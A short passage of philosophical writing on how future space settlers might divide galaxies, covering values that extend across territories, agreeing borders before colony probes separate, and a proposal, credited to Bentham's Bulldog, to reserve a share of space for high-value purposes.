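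Some values concern what happens in everyone's territory. A person who holds the threshold view of suffering wouldn't be satisfied with peace in her own galaxies if someone elsewhere were in agony, so she would need a ban that applied everywhere. Average welfare across everyone also depends on how people in other territories live. Agents who value burning resources for its own sake would use up their share and then try to take someone else's.

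The settlers would have to agree on borders and common rules before their probes separated, because colonies in different groups of galaxies may never be able to renegotiate. Bentham's Bulldog mentions a smaller step, a rule that reserves some share of space for a high-value purpose. Such a rule doesn't settle who decides which purposes qualify. People with power at the time will draw up the division, before most of the minds that have to live with it exist.
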